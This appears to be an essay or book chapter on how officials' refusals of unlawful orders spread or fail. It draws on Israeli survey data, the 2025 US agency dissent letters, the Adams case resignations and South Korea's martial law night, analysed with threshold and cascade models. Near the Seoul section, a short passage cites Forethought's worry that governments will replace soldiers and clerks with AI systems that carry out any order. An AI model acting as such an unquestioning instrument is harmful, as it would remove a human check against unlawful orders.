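In January 2023 Israel's new government announced that it would curb the Supreme Court's powers and replace the ministries' career legal advisers with political appointees. Large protests followed against the plan, which opponents called the legal overhaul. *Career Civil Servants' Socially Embedded Responses to Democratic Backsliding* (Alon-Barkat, Gilad and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 394 mid-level and senior civil servants from 27 ministries, conducted about six weeks after the announcement. The subject was too sensitive for official channels, so the researchers sent the link through universities, professional networks, personal contacts and social media. The sample overrepresented highly educated officials, who were more likely to oppose the overhaul.

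The researchers mainly asked officials whether their family and close friends thought the overhaul endangered democracy, to avoid asking directly for the officials' own views. They assumed that people in a divided country tend to share the views of those close to them. Most respondents saw a threat, but the answers covered the whole scale, so the bureaucracy was not united in secret opposition. Religiosity and gender together accounted for 46.5 per cent of the variation. One respondent complained that civil servants used tricks and leaks to frustrate their minister, and an official with that view would take a colleague's refusal as proof that the minister was right.

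The table compares officials who scored above the median on perceived danger to democracy with the rest.

| | Saw more danger | Saw less danger |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly inclined to leave for a job at similar pay | 36% | 20% |
| Expected to voice their views at work | 17% | 28% |
| Expected to put effort into their work | 17% | 28% |

The last two questions asked officials to compare the next five years with the past, and about 60 per cent expected no change. Across the whole sample, an official who was one standard deviation more worried about democracy was 0.32 standard deviations more inclined to leave and 0.25 less inclined to speak up or to work hard. These effects are moderate. According to the study's online appendix, worry about democracy and officials' views of the past together explained about 10 per cent of the variation in the wish to leave, and about 7 per cent for speaking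 up and for working hard.

Respondents' intentions to leave gave some indication of what they later did. In May 2024 the researchers contacted the 50 respondents who had left an email address, and 43 replied. Seven of the ten who had been strongly inclined to leave had left or looked for work outside government, compared with five of the 21 who had been little inclined to leave.

Under a threshold model, this pattern looks worse for opponents of the overhaul than the percentages alone would indicate. The officials most worried about democracy probably have the lowest thresholds for refusing, and they are the ones who leave. In the ten-lawyer office, nobody refused when the instigator was away. If she resigns quietly in March, none of her nine colleagues will refuse the unlawful order in June, and the office will appear never to have had any objection. Worried officials who stay expect to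 say less, so their colleagues will learn less about their views too.

The survey asked how much officials would say about their units' work, which need not have concerned the overhaul, and it did not ask what their colleagues were doing. So it doesn't show whether worried officials would have spoken up if others had. Earlier interview studies, which Alon-Barkat and colleagues review, found several reasons for silence. Brazilian officials kept quiet to protect themselves, because they thought speaking would be useless, and because they felt estranged from Bolsonaro's appointees. American officials in the first Trump administration kept quiet because they were committed to political neutrality. A colleague's refusal might reassure officials who are afraid or discouraged, but it would have much less effect on those who, like the oldest of the nine lawyers, think it their duty to go along.

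### Five declarations in eleven weeks

Kucinskas and Costa Silveira interviewed 82 Brazilian and 79 American civil servants about the Bolsonaro years and Trump's first term. The Brazilians had tended to act together and in public, while the Americans had acted alone and more cautiously. In the summer of 2025, early in Trump's second term, American officials became much less cautious. On 9 June, staff of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, published the Bethesda Declaration, a letter of protest to their director. By the end of August, staff at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), NASA, the National Science Foundation (NSF), and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had also published letters of protest.

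| Agency | Published in 2025 | Signatures | By name | What happened to signers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 9 June | About 340 | About 90 | One on paid leave for about six months, then reinstated |
| EPA | 30 June | 270 to 300 | About 140 serving employees | Reprimands, unpaid suspensions, about 15 dismissals |
| NASA | 21 July | Nearly 300 | Roughly half | No discipline |
| NSF | The same week | About 150 | One | No discipline |
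| FEMA | 25 August | More than 180 | About 35 | More than a dozen on paid leave for eight months, then reinstated |

The signature counts are approximate, partly because letters gained signatures after publication and several included both current and former staff. For the EPA letter, the Office of Senator Van Hollen (2026) gives about 270 current and former staff, while Government Executive's *EPA workers fired over dissent letter appeal to MSPB* (2025) gives nearly 300 employees. All outcomes except the EPA's come from *EPA Alone Pursues Discipline Against Federal Workers Who Signed Dissent Letter* (2026) by Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER). PEER is a campaign group helping dismissed EPA signers with their case, so it has an interest in showing that only the EPA is pursuing discipline.

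The signers said openly that they disagreed but went on doing their jobs, so none of the letters was a refusal. By contrast, federal prosecutors had resigned that February over an order to drop a corruption case. Those who signed by name did stop pretending to agree. Signers were a small minority, though. The EPA had roughly 15,000 employees, so fewer than one in fifty signed. The rest may have agreed with the administration, objected but feared for their jobs, disapproved of civil servants who sign such letters, or never heard of the letter. The signatures give a minimum for the disagreement in each agency but almost no information about the maximum.

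### What the EPA did to its signers

On 3 July, three days after the declaration, the EPA put 144 employees on leave and began investigating them, according to a New York Times report quoted in MS NOW's *EPA scrambles to punish staffers who signed onto anti-Trump 'dissent' statement*. The agency's press office said the EPA had a "zero-tolerance policy" for career bureaucrats who unlawfully undermined the agenda voters had chosen.

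Nathanael Nicols, an assistant general counsel for employment law at the EPA, warned senior legal officials in an email of 2 July not to retaliate against the signers, according to PEER's *Blockbuster New Documents Show EPA Employees Should Never Have Been Fired* (2026). The agency's top ethics official had also found "no ethics concern" in employees signing on their own time and in a personal capacity. Lee Zeldin, who heads the agency, disciplined employees anyway. The signers had no way of knowing that people in the legal and ethics offices were on their side until the emails came out the following spring, after E&E News, an energy and environment news service, obtained them through a freedom of information request.

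Government Executive reports that most of the employees under investigation received a letter of reprimand or two weeks' unpaid suspension. Scientific American's *EPA Fires 'Dissent' Statement Signers*, citing the advocacy group Stand Up for Science, reports that the agency had fired five signers and sent removal notices to four more. By early October it had dismissed about 15, seven of them still in their one-year probationary period. The agency said it had chosen people in public-facing posts, which require "alignment with the agency's communication strategies", and argued that employees must avoid conduct that damages morale and interferes with its work. PEER's general counsel, Joanna Citron Day, called the public-facing argument an excuse, because personnel policy lets employees speak on public matters if they make clear that they are speaking for themselves.

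In early December, six of the dismissed employees appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals. They alleged that the EPA had violated their right to free speech and retaliated against them for their perceived politics, according to Bloomberg Government's *Fired EPA Employees File First Amendment Challenges at MSPB* (2025). PEER listed the case as still pending the following May. *EPA Staff Challenge Suspensions Over Critical Open Letter* (Mehta, 2026) reports that fifteen suspended employees had filed complaints with the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates reprisals against whistleblowers. On the declaration's first anniversary, Democratic senators demanded that Zeldin reverse the punishments (Bogardus, 2026, *Senate Democrats demand EPA rehire dissent letter signers*). In July, seven former employees sued for reinstatement, claiming that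 the agency had singled them out because they had fewer job protections (Wagner, 2026, *Fired EPA dissenters sue for reinstatement, alleging First Amendment violations*).

Even if the courts or the board eventually vindicate the signers, the rulings may come too late to influence colleagues who are deciding whether to sign something now. Those colleagues know that the agency investigated about 140 named signers, punished most of them and dismissed about one in ten, and that nobody at NASA was punished for signing a similar letter. In Kuran's terms, the two agencies attached different reputational consequences to the same public preference. A union leader quoted in Government Executive says help is also harder to get because the EPA has terminated most of its union contracts and the appeals bodies are "essentially frozen".

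### Copies, or answers to the same events

Five letters in eleven weeks look like a cascade. The later ones followed the format of the NIH staff letter, with a public text, a list of names and a count of anonymous supporters, and most called themselves declarations. Stand Up for Science helped publish several of them. A template and an experienced organiser make a letter easier to write and less frightening to sign. EPA staff could also see that, three weeks after the Bethesda Declaration, NIH had disciplined nobody for signing it.

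But the same grievances had built up in all five agencies since January, among them staff cuts, cancelled programmes and political control over expert work. If officials had each reacted to these grievances independently, the letters would have arrived at about the same time anyway. FEMA's signers published their letter four days before the twentieth anniversary of Hurricane Katrina and called it the Katrina Declaration, so the anniversary may explain its timing. Punishment at the EPA did not stop the letters, since NASA's came out less than three weeks after the EPA put its signers on leave.

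The later signers probably copied the form of the NIH letter, but it is much less certain that the letter gave them the courage to protest. They could have copied it even if all of them would otherwise have protested in some other way. To show a cascade, one would need to find signers at the later agencies who had objections in May but would not have signed anything without the NIH letter. Their dated drafts and messages might settle the question. Interviews would be less reliable, because many of Milgram's defiant subjects were probably wrong about whether their colleagues' example had influenced them. Even then, the evidence would show only that objections had spread. Nobody has shown that any of the letters led an official to refuse an order.

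### What an anonymous signature reveals

Almost three quarters of the signatures at NIH were anonymous, as were about four fifths at FEMA and all but one at the NSF. Anonymous signers get some of the satisfaction of saying what they think and, if the organisers keep their names secret, face none of the consequences. But their signatures don't reveal an agency's private preferences as a secret ballot would, because only some employees signed and supporters of the administration had no way to record their view.

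The share of anonymous signatures shows that many people who objected were unwilling to be seen objecting, but it shows much less about their thresholds. Suppose an NIH scientist signed anonymously although she knew that about 90 colleagues would sign by name. Her threshold for signing by name was then above 90, but it could have been 91 or 9,000, or she might never have signed by name. If she didn't know about the 90, her choice doesn't even show that her threshold was above 90. Some people also withhold their names for reasons that no number of colleagues would change, such as a spouse in the same agency or a fear of threats from strangers.

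The named signatures are hard to interpret too. The organisers published all the names at once, so nobody had to go first, and a named signer might have signed only because she knew that dozens of others had. The one NSF employee who signed by name was the president of the staff union, who was speaking for his members as well as himself.

Five cases are too few to settle whether fear of punishment explains the anonymity, because the agencies differ in so many ways, including how many former employees signed. If fear were the explanation, the share of anonymous signatures should have risen after the EPA put its signers on leave. The very high shares at the NSF and FEMA are consistent with that. But the share was only about half at NASA, three weeks after the suspensions, and most of NIH's signers were anonymous before any agency punished anyone.

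Anonymous signatures also do less than named ones to encourage others. A scientist who reads that 250 colleagues have signed anonymously learns that doubts are common, which weakens any pluralistic ignorance. But she doesn't learn whether anyone in her own laboratory signed, and she can't act together with people she can't identify. The organisers of a future letter could learn more about thresholds by asking on the form how many colleagues each anonymous signer would need to see sign by name before doing the same.

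## When refusals stop an order, and when officials are replaced

None of the 2025 declarations stopped an order, because the people who signed them kept working. An official who refuses an order withholds her work, but the order fails only if nobody else will carry it out.

### One signature or many hands

Suppose an agency has 20 lawyers, and its general counsel needs one of them to sign a memorandum. He can ask them one at a time, and he fails only if all 20 refuse. But if he needs the grant files of 20 regions read by Friday, and each lawyer is the only one who knows her region's files, a single refusal is enough to stop him.

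Suppose for now that each of n officials refuses independently with probability q. An order that needs a signature from any one of them fails only if they all refuse, which has probability q^n. An order that needs all n signatures succeeds only if none of them refuses, which has probability (1 − q)^n, so it fails with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n.

| 20 officials, each refusing with probability q | Chance of stopping an order that needs one signature | Chance of stopping an order that needs every hand |
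|---|---|---|
| q = 0.9 | 12% | Practically 100% |
| q = 0.1 | 1 in 100 billion billion | 88% |

Even if every lawyer in the office were 90 per cent likely to refuse, the general counsel would still get his signature about seven times out of eight. If every lawyer were 90 per cent likely to comply, he would still fail to get all the files read about seven times out of eight.

Few orders need every official, and a superior with a few people to spare has little to fear from scattered refusals. If 15 of the 20 lawyers could get through the files, it would take six refusals to stop the work. At q = 0.1, the chance of that is about 1 per cent, compared with 88 per cent if all 20 were needed. At q = 0.3, the chance of six or more refusals is about 58 per cent.

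The assumption of independence is unrealistic, because lawyers in one office have read the same statute, often trained under the same people, and hear about one another's decisions. In the extreme case, all 20 always do the same thing. If they refuse nine times in ten, they stop the signature 90 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent when they decide independently. If they refuse one time in ten, they stop the reading of the files only 10 per cent of the time, down from 88 per cent. Acting together therefore makes it easier to block an order that needs one signature and harder to block one that needs everyone's work. A refusal cascade is most useful against a signature order, but it has to reach every lawyer, since any one of them can sign.

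The superior also chooses whom to ask, and he will start with the lawyer he thinks most willing. If all 20 refuse, he may hire someone else or sign the memorandum himself. Adding one person who is certain to comply reduces the chance that everyone refuses from q^n to zero. In October 1973 President Nixon wanted to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate break-in. The attorney general resigned rather than do it, and his deputy also refused. Robert Bork, who was next in line, dismissed Cox the same evening. The two refusals did not stop the order, but they may have contributed to the public outcry that forced Nixon to accept a new special prosecutor within two weeks.

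### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), distinguished two responses to an organisation that is going wrong. Members can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. An official who objects in a memorandum is using voice, and one who resigns and publishes her reasons is using both.

Colleagues have good reason to believe her, because she gives up her job by resigning. Suppose Anna's colleague thinks it equally likely that she believes an order is unlawful and that she merely dislikes the minister. She would grumble over lunch in either case, so he learns nothing from her grumbling. If she would resign one time in five over an unlawful order but only one time in fifty out of dislike, her resignation makes the first explanation ten times as likely as the second. Her resignation is weaker evidence if a law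 firm has already offered her twice the salary.

Hirschman worried that the people who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave. When the keenest parents move their children to private schools, for example, the public schools lose the parents who would have fought hardest to improve them. Government offices may lose the officials with the lowest thresholds for refusing in the same way, as the Israeli survey suggested. The second official to refuse has company if the first stays in her job, but may not if she leaves. By the time another unlawful order arrives, her replacement may be someone chosen for his willingness to comply.

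Hirschman thought voice worked best when backed by a credible threat of exit. In March 2004 and January 2021, presidents gave way to officials who had said they would resign but had not yet done so. Once an official has resigned, the president has no reason to change course except to prevent further resignations. Threatening to resign is also pointless if the president would be glad to see the official go.

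### Manhattan, February 2025

On 10 February 2025 Emil Bove, the acting deputy attorney general, ordered federal prosecutors in Manhattan to drop their corruption case against New York's mayor, Eric Adams. A grand jury had indicted Adams the previous September over travel benefits and campaign contributions allegedly received from Turkish nationals. He had pleaded not guilty, and his trial was due to start on 21 April. Bove said the case looked politically motivated, because investigators had speeded it up after Adams criticised President Biden's immigration policies. He also said it was keeping the mayor from helping with immigration enforcement. Bove had not assessed the strength of the evidence before deciding, and he wanted a dismissal "without prejudice", which would let the department bring the charges again.

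Danielle Sassoon, whom the Trump administration had promoted, had run the Manhattan office for three weeks. She was a Republican and had clerked for Justice Antonin Scalia. In *Resignation Letter of Danielle Sassoon*, dated 12 February, Sassoon (2025) told Attorney General Pam Bondi that she could not make either of Bove's arguments in good faith. She described the dismissal as a trade in which Adams would escape prosecution in return for help with immigration. She wrote that at a meeting on 31 January the mayor's lawyers had "repeatedly urged what amounted to a quid pro quo", and that Bove had ordered the collection of notes taken by one of her prosecutors. She did not doubt the evidence, and her office had proposed also charging Adams with conspiring to obstruct justice. She asked to meet Bondi, and offered to resign if Bondi would neither meet her nor reconsider.

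Bondi's department did neither. According to *‘It was never going to be me’*, a CNN report by Scannell, Perez and colleagues based on interviews with more than a dozen officials, Sassoon had called a meeting of her whole office for that Wednesday. The meeting, which never took place, would have been the one occasion when all the Manhattan prosecutors heard her reasons together and saw how their colleagues reacted.

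Sassoon resigned by email at about 1:50 on Thursday afternoon, and Bove (2025) accepted her resignation that day in an eight-page letter. He moved the case to Washington, put two of her prosecutors, Hagan Scotten and Derek Wikstrom, on paid leave, and announced two investigations that would help decide whether they kept their jobs. He invited both prosecutors to contact him directly if they had wanted to obey but their superiors had stopped them. He denied that there was any trade. In his view, Sassoon had violated her oath by putting her own judgement above the policies of an elected president and a Senate-confirmed attorney general.

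Scotten resigned on Friday instead. In *Resignation Letter from Assistant United States Attorney*, he corrected Bove, writing that Sassoon had never asked him to file the motion, so he had never had the chance to refuse. He agreed with her completely, however, and added that he did not share other critics' generally negative view of the administration. He expected Bove to find somebody who was "enough of a fool, or enough of a coward" to file the motion, but wrote that "it was never going to be me."

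Scotten was claiming a threshold of zero, meaning that he would have refused even if nobody else had. That may well be true, but he said it after Sassoon had resigned, and most of Milgram's defiant subjects also said they would have stopped without anybody's example. Scotten had less to lose by resigning, too, because by Friday Bove had already cut off his access to the office and put him under an investigation that could end in his dismissal.

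### An hour to find a signer

On Thursday Bove had turned to Washington. He asked John Keller, the acting head of the Justice Department's Public Integrity Section, which prosecutes corrupt officials, and Kevin Driscoll, a senior career prosecutor who oversaw it. Both resigned. According to Scannell and colleagues, the section's lawyers were toasting them at a bar near the office when they learned that Bove wanted to talk to three more prosecutors. The three went back to the office, joined a video call, and tried to talk him out of it. When he insisted, they all resigned during the call and returned to the bar. The New Republic's *The DOJ Lawyer Who Quit the Job He Loved* names the other Washington officials who left that month as Jennifer Clarke, Robert Heberle and Marco Palmieri.

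On Friday morning Bove held another video meeting with the rest of the section, which had about 30 lawyers. He wanted two of them to sign the motion. According to Reuters, in Free Malaysia Today's *US prosecutor agrees to seek dismissal of NYC mayor’s charges* (2025), he gave them an hour to decide among themselves who would sign.

Witnesses disagree about what Bove threatened. Axios' *Trump's DOJ is at war with its own prosecutors* cites a Reuters report that he warned the lawyers they could all lose their jobs if nobody signed. Scannell and colleagues heard of no explicit threat to dismiss anyone. Ryan Crosswell, one of the lawyers at the meeting, wrote in *My Resignation Letter* that Bove suggested a signer could expect a leadership post. According to Crosswell, Bove also made clear that there would be professional consequences if nobody filed the motion, and mentioned what he had done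 to the New York prosecutors.

In July, while the Senate was considering his nomination to an appeals court, Bove (2025) wrote to its Judiciary Committee that he had never meant to threaten or reward anybody. He quoted a transcript, made by a whistleblower's lawyers from a recording, in which he told the section that he respected their right to disagree and did not want to put pressure on any particular lawyer. According to the same transcript, he said the section's new leaders would be people "willing to follow the Chain of Command". Associated Press' *New whistleblower emerges against Trump lawyer ahead of confirmation vote* (2025), which reviewed quotations from the recording, reports that he also said that those who signed would emerge as leaders of the section. Crosswell was by then running for Congress as a Democrat, and Bove wanted a judgeship, so neither was a neutral witness. Whether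 Bove explicitly threatened the lawyers on the call may have mattered little to them, since they had watched him suspend two prosecutors in New York the day before.

They met without him afterwards and considered resigning together. Most of them agreed that one person should sign. Ed Sullivan, a veteran career prosecutor, volunteered, and sources told Reuters that he did it to spare his colleagues. One of them called him a hero. The motion went to the court that evening with the names of Bove, Sullivan and Antoinette Bacon, a supervisor in the criminal division, according to Michigan Public's *Fallout from Eric Adams case continues at the Justice Department* (2025).

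By this formula, if each of the 30 lawyers had independently been 90 per cent likely to refuse, the chance that all of them refused would have been about 4 per cent. Because Bove asked for two signers, he would also have fallen short if 29 had refused, which brings his chance of falling short to about 18 per cent. For an even chance that nobody would sign, each lawyer would have had to be almost 98 per cent likely to refuse.

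Loyalty to colleagues also helped Bove. In Kuran's model, refusing becomes easier as more people refuse. But in the Public Integrity Section, each refusal added to the number of people who might lose their jobs if nobody signed, which gave the next lawyer another reason to sign. Suppose signing would do a lawyer 20 points of harm, in conscience and reputation, and dismissal would do him 10. If he cares only about himself, he refuses. If he also minds each colleague's dismissal one-twentieth as much as his own, then with 29 colleagues at risk the harm from refusing is 10 + 14.5, or 24.5 points, and he signs. In an office of 15 it would be 17, and he would still refuse. Milgram's subject who kept giving shocks so that the experimenter could finish sooner reasoned a little like this.

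A unanimous refusal probably would not have stopped the dismissal. Bove signed the motion himself, and he maintained that the attorney general had the power to file it, as did the prosecutors in New York. The section could have denied him the signature of a career prosecutor. Crosswell thought Bove wanted two such signatures to make the motion look legitimate. The Guardian, which Bove quotes in his defence, reported that he told the lawyers two names were standard practice.

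Sullivan's signature protected the section for a while. In *Opening Statement of Ryan Crosswell*, Crosswell told members of Congress that one attorney had signed "to stop the destruction of the section". But press reports that March said the department was cutting it to a handful of lawyers and sending the rest to other work. Officials who sign under such a threat have to trust that it won't be carried out later anyway.

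### How the case ended

The judge, Dale Ho, had to approve the dismissal. He appointed an outside lawyer, Paul Clement, to present arguments because the prosecution and defence both wanted the case dismissed. In *United States of America v. Eric Adams*, Ho (2025) dismissed the case on 2 April, but with prejudice, so the department could never bring the same charges again. He found no evidence that the New York prosecutors had improper motives. He called the department's first reason "not just thin, but pretextual", and wrote of the second that everything "smacks of a bargain".

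He nevertheless refused to keep the prosecution going. When one prosecutor wants to drop a case for bad reasons, a court can deny the motion and the government can give the case to another prosecutor. But if the objection is to the Justice Department's own reasons, there is nobody else to take the case, and a court cannot make the department prosecute. A trial needs willing prosecutors and the department's support, while dropping the case needed only a motion and the judge's consent.

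Sassoon wanted the prosecution to continue, and it did not. But she had also objected that a dismissal without prejudice would leave the mayor under threat of new charges, and Ho removed that threat by dismissing the case with prejudice. It is hard to tell how much the resignations influenced him, because Sassoon had predicted that he would conduct a searching inquiry whatever her office did, and Clement had recommended a dismissal with prejudice. The resignations did make her reasons public, along with a detailed account of the 31 January meeting that the department had not volunteered.

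Three more prosecutors resigned on 22 April, bringing the total to 11. The department had kept Wikstrom, Celia Cohen and Andrew Rohrbach on leave and then, by their account, asked them to admit that their office had done wrong by refusing to drop the case. ABA Journal's *3 Eric Adams prosecutors won't confess 'wrongdoing when there was none'* quotes their answer: "We will not confess wrongdoing when there was none."

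The pattern of the 11 resignations in ten weeks suggests that most were not part of a cascade, though they look like one. All 11 prosecutors had worked on the case, received the order to drop it, or, like Crosswell, sat in the meeting where Bove asked for signers. The news of Sassoon's resignation reached every federal prosecutor in the country, but hardly any of those whom Bove did not ask resigned over it. The prosecutors seem to have refused as the order reached them, and each may have been reacting to the order rather than to the other resignations, like Granovetter's people putting up umbrellas in the rain.

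The comparison is a little unfair because prosecutors who never received the order had nothing to refuse. They could only have resigned in sympathy, which is a lot to ask. The three who quit on the video call are the most likely exception. They had just been drinking with colleagues who were toasting two men for doing the same thing, so they knew at least one part of the department would admire them.

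### Seoul, December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law shortly before half past ten on the night of 3 December 2024. His commanders' first decree banned all political activity, including that of the National Assembly. But the constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members demands it. To keep it in force, Yoon needed many soldiers and police to act within a couple of hours, either shutting members out of the building or removing them before 151 could vote.

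Hundreds of soldiers did go to the Assembly, and some broke windows to get in. Staff blocked the corridors with furniture, and a crowd gathered outside. At about one in the morning, 190 members voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it before dawn.

Several officers later testified that they had stalled or refused. Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces, said that Yoon had telephoned and told him to break down the doors and bring out the people inside. Kwak said he thought the order was unlawful and did not carry it out. Yoon denied giving it. Prosecutors charged Kwak over his part in the operation, so he had good reason to stress his reluctance. The Constitutional Court, on its own initiative, also called Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defence Command, who described similar instructions from his own commander. He said he replied that his unit could not do this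 alone, suggested that the commander speak to the head of the special forces, and told the troops following him to stop before they crossed the river to the Assembly.

The Defence Counterintelligence Command had orders to seize the National Election Commission's computer servers. The officer in charge, Jung Sung-woo, consulted the command's lawyers. According to their testimony, all seven objected, and Jung told his teams to keep their distance from the commission's offices. Soldiers from another command had already entered its headquarters and photographed the servers.

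The seven lawyers knew about one another's objections because they were advising on the same question in the same office. There is much less evidence that the commanders knew about one another's reluctance. Cho suggested that his superior consult the special forces, so he knew they had a similar task. He seems not to have known that Kwak was reluctant, since referring the question to a willing commander might have got the members dragged out. The officers could all see the crowd and the vote on television, and each had reasons to fear a trial afterwards. Their refusals were therefore probably closer to independent decisions than to a cascade, except in the Counterintelligence Command, where the lawyers' objections changed what Jung did and Jung changed what his teams did.

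This was possible because many people had to carry out the order. No single officer had to stand up in front of the others, and hardly any of them refused openly. Cho told his superior that the job was too big and quietly halted a column of troops. Slow work was as good as refusal that night because the Assembly needed only two and a half hours. Delay would have been useless against Bove, who needed three names on a motion and could wait until evening for them. Staying in post also helped, because if Cho had resigned when he received the order, his deputy might have taken the troops across the river.

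*Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, says that the commanders' refusals "probably prevented a greater catastrophe". The Constitutional Court gave a slightly broader explanation when it removed Yoon from office in April 2025, crediting both the citizens who resisted and the soldiers and police who did their duties passively. Yoon also had more than one unit to call on, so he never strictly needed everyone's cooperation. If two units each had an independent 88 per cent chance of failing, and either could have cleared the chamber, the chance of both failing would have been about 77 per cent.

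Forethought's larger concern is that governments will replace soldiers and clerks with AI systems that carry out whatever they are told. In the formula for orders that need everyone's cooperation, each replacement lowers n. With q at 0.1, the chance that at least one person refuses falls from 88 per cent with 20 people to 41 per cent with five. An order that once needed a brigade might eventually need one person at a keyboard, making it as easy to carry out as one that needs only a signature.

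### How superiors stop a cascade, and when it backfires

Bove's first method was to transfer the case from the people who had refused it to others who could decide. He did this twice, first from New York to the heads of the section and then to its ordinary lawyers. The first transfer led to five more resignations, because he went to the officials next in the chain of command, and they thought much as Sassoon did. Each transfer to people who share the objection produces more refusals, which the next group will hear about. A superior who can pick an outsider avoids this problem.

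Punishing the first official who refuses changes what the others expect. Bove announced Scotten's and Wikstrom's suspension in the same letter that accepted Sassoon's resignation. On Friday he told the section that she had resigned about ten minutes before he was going to put her on leave, according to the transcript that the Associated Press reviewed. President Trump told reporters that she had been "actually fired", according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Order to Drop Adams Case Fuels Resignations in DC, NYC* (2025). An official who is seen to have chosen to go gives colleagues an example they could follow, but if they believe that her superiors dismissed her, they see mainly what happens to people like her.

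The one-hour deadline left the section's lawyers no time to take advice, talk to their families, or find out what colleagues elsewhere would do. But Bove took a risk by asking them to choose among themselves, because about 30 people who shared an objection could then discuss it and learn how many of them were ready to leave. They did consider leaving together. If he had telephoned them one at a time, each would have had to guess what the others would do.

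Bove succeeded because he asked for volunteers. If he had demanded that everybody sign, each lawyer would have had to decide by her own conscience whether to refuse. Asking for only one or two signers let the others avoid taking part, and made anyone who held out partly responsible for what happened to them all. It also gave the group an easy way to end the confrontation. The Guardian reported that Bove told them he did not want to know who was opposed to signing. This spared the objectors from punishment, but it also meant that nobody outside the room would ever see a count of them.

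Punishment makes refusing less attractive to the people who watch it, but it may also give them something new to object to. In the ten-lawyer office, a harsher general counsel who made refusing worth one point less raised every lawyer's threshold by one. If his harshness also raised each lawyer's private preference for opposing the order by 0.1, the two effects would cancel out, and a larger increase would lower the thresholds. The balance depends on whether the onlookers think the punishment was deserved and whether they expect to be punished next.

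Crosswell is the clearest case of a backfire. He had no role in prosecuting Adams, and he resigned after Sullivan had signed, when the danger to his job had passed. He said in a television interview that the last straw was "what happened to my colleagues", according to *CNN*, a notice from Singleton Schreiber, the law firm he later joined. His letter of resignation, written at the time, also dwells on how Bove had treated the section. The three New York prosecutors who resigned in April reacted to their own punishment. They had spent two months on leave without quitting, and resigned only after they were asked to express regret, according to Bloomberg Law's *Adams Prosecutors Resign, Saying DOJ Asked Them to ‘Confess’* (2025) and other outlets. The department could probably have kept them, or at least kept them quiet, by asking for less.

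These are four people, and most of the section did not resign over the case that February, so on the whole Bove's methods worked. They worked partly because he did not mind losing the people who left. After the resignations, the attorney general's chief of staff, Chad Mizelle, said that such prosecutors had "no place at DOJ", and senior officials had already considered abolishing the section. By contrast, the presidents in 2004 and 2021 faced departures that would have embarrassed them or left the department unable to function.

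### After the Adams case

The administration later replaced prosecutors who would not do what it wanted, with mixed results. In September 2025 Erik Siebert, the U.S. attorney in eastern Virginia, left under pressure after his office found too little evidence to charge two of the president's opponents, James Comey and Letitia James. His successor, Lindsey Halligan, was a White House aide who had never been a prosecutor. She took the Comey case to the grand jury herself and signed the indictment alone. In November a federal judge ruled that her appointment was unlawful and dismissed both cases. The charges might have survived that ruling if a career prosecutor had also signed, so the reluctance of Siebert's staff mattered even though the administration had found someone willing to sign.

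In January 2026 about half a dozen federal prosecutors in Minnesota resigned together. According to newspaper reports, they objected to pressure to investigate the widow of Renee Good, whom an immigration agent had shot dead in Minneapolis, and to the Justice Department's handling of the shooting. Among them was Joseph Thompson, who had recently run the office and led its largest fraud investigation. The department could send other lawyers to handle any single case, as it had in New York, but it was harder to replace prosecutors who had worked on the fraud cases for years. The office also faced a surge of court petitions from detained immigrants. Lawyers on loan from other agencies took on some of the petitions, and judges complained that the government was missing their deadlines. The resignations probably did more to slow the office's work on fraud and detention cases than to stop the order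 that provoked them.

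## When a spreading refusal is mistaken or illegitimate

Most of the prosecutors and officers who refused orders in Manhattan and Seoul knew the facts first-hand. Officials who know less may refuse because colleagues who seem to know more have refused, and a whole office can make a mistake this way. Refusals can also spread among officials who merely dislike a policy, and an elected government can fairly ask what entitles them to block it.

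### How a line of sensible people goes wrong

In 1992 the economist Abhijit Banerjee and, in a separate paper, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch explained how people can follow one another into error even when they only want to be right and neither fear punishment nor seek approval. This happens through an informational cascade, in which people follow earlier choices and disregard their own evidence.

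Suppose a general counsel asks his lawyers one at a time, in front of the others, whether they will work on an order. Before anyone reads the statute, the order is equally likely to be lawful or unlawful. Each lawyer reads the statute alone and has a 70 per cent chance of reaching the right answer. The lawyers see their colleagues' earlier choices but don't hear their reasons. Each refuses if she thinks the order is probably unlawful, complies if she thinks it is probably lawful, and tosses a coin if the evidence is evenly balanced. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) work through the steps in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, using three people called Ann, Bob and Carol.

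Ann decides first and has only her own reading to go on, so when she refuses, everyone knows she read the order as unlawful. If Bob read it the same way, he refuses too. If he read it as lawful, the two readings cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose he refuses. Carol knows that Ann thought the order was unlawful and that Bob probably did. Even if Carol reads it as lawful, she should put the chance that it is unlawful at about 57 per cent, so she refuses. She would also have refused if she had read it as unlawful, so the next lawyer learns nothing from her choice. Every lawyer after her is therefore in the same position as Carol.

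The chance that Ann and Bob both choose correctly is 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.15), or 0.595. The chance that both choose wrongly is 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.35), or 0.195. Otherwise they disagree, their readings cancel out, and Carol chooses as if she were first. The share of cascades that settle on the wrong answer is therefore 0.195 ÷ (0.595 + 0.195), or about 25 per cent, only slightly better than the 30 per cent error rate of a lawyer who ignores her colleagues.

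The lawyers would do much better if nine of them wrote down their readings before anyone acted and then followed the majority.

| Chance that one lawyer reads the order correctly | Wrong if she decides alone | Wrong cascades | Wrong majorities among nine written readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 43% | 38% |
| 70% | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| 95% | 5% | 3% | 1 in 30,000 |

If Ann and Bob refuse a lawful order, the other seven lawyers may all refuse too, even if each of them correctly read the order as lawful. The nine refusals would look like overwhelming evidence that the order was unlawful, but they would provide little more information than the first two.

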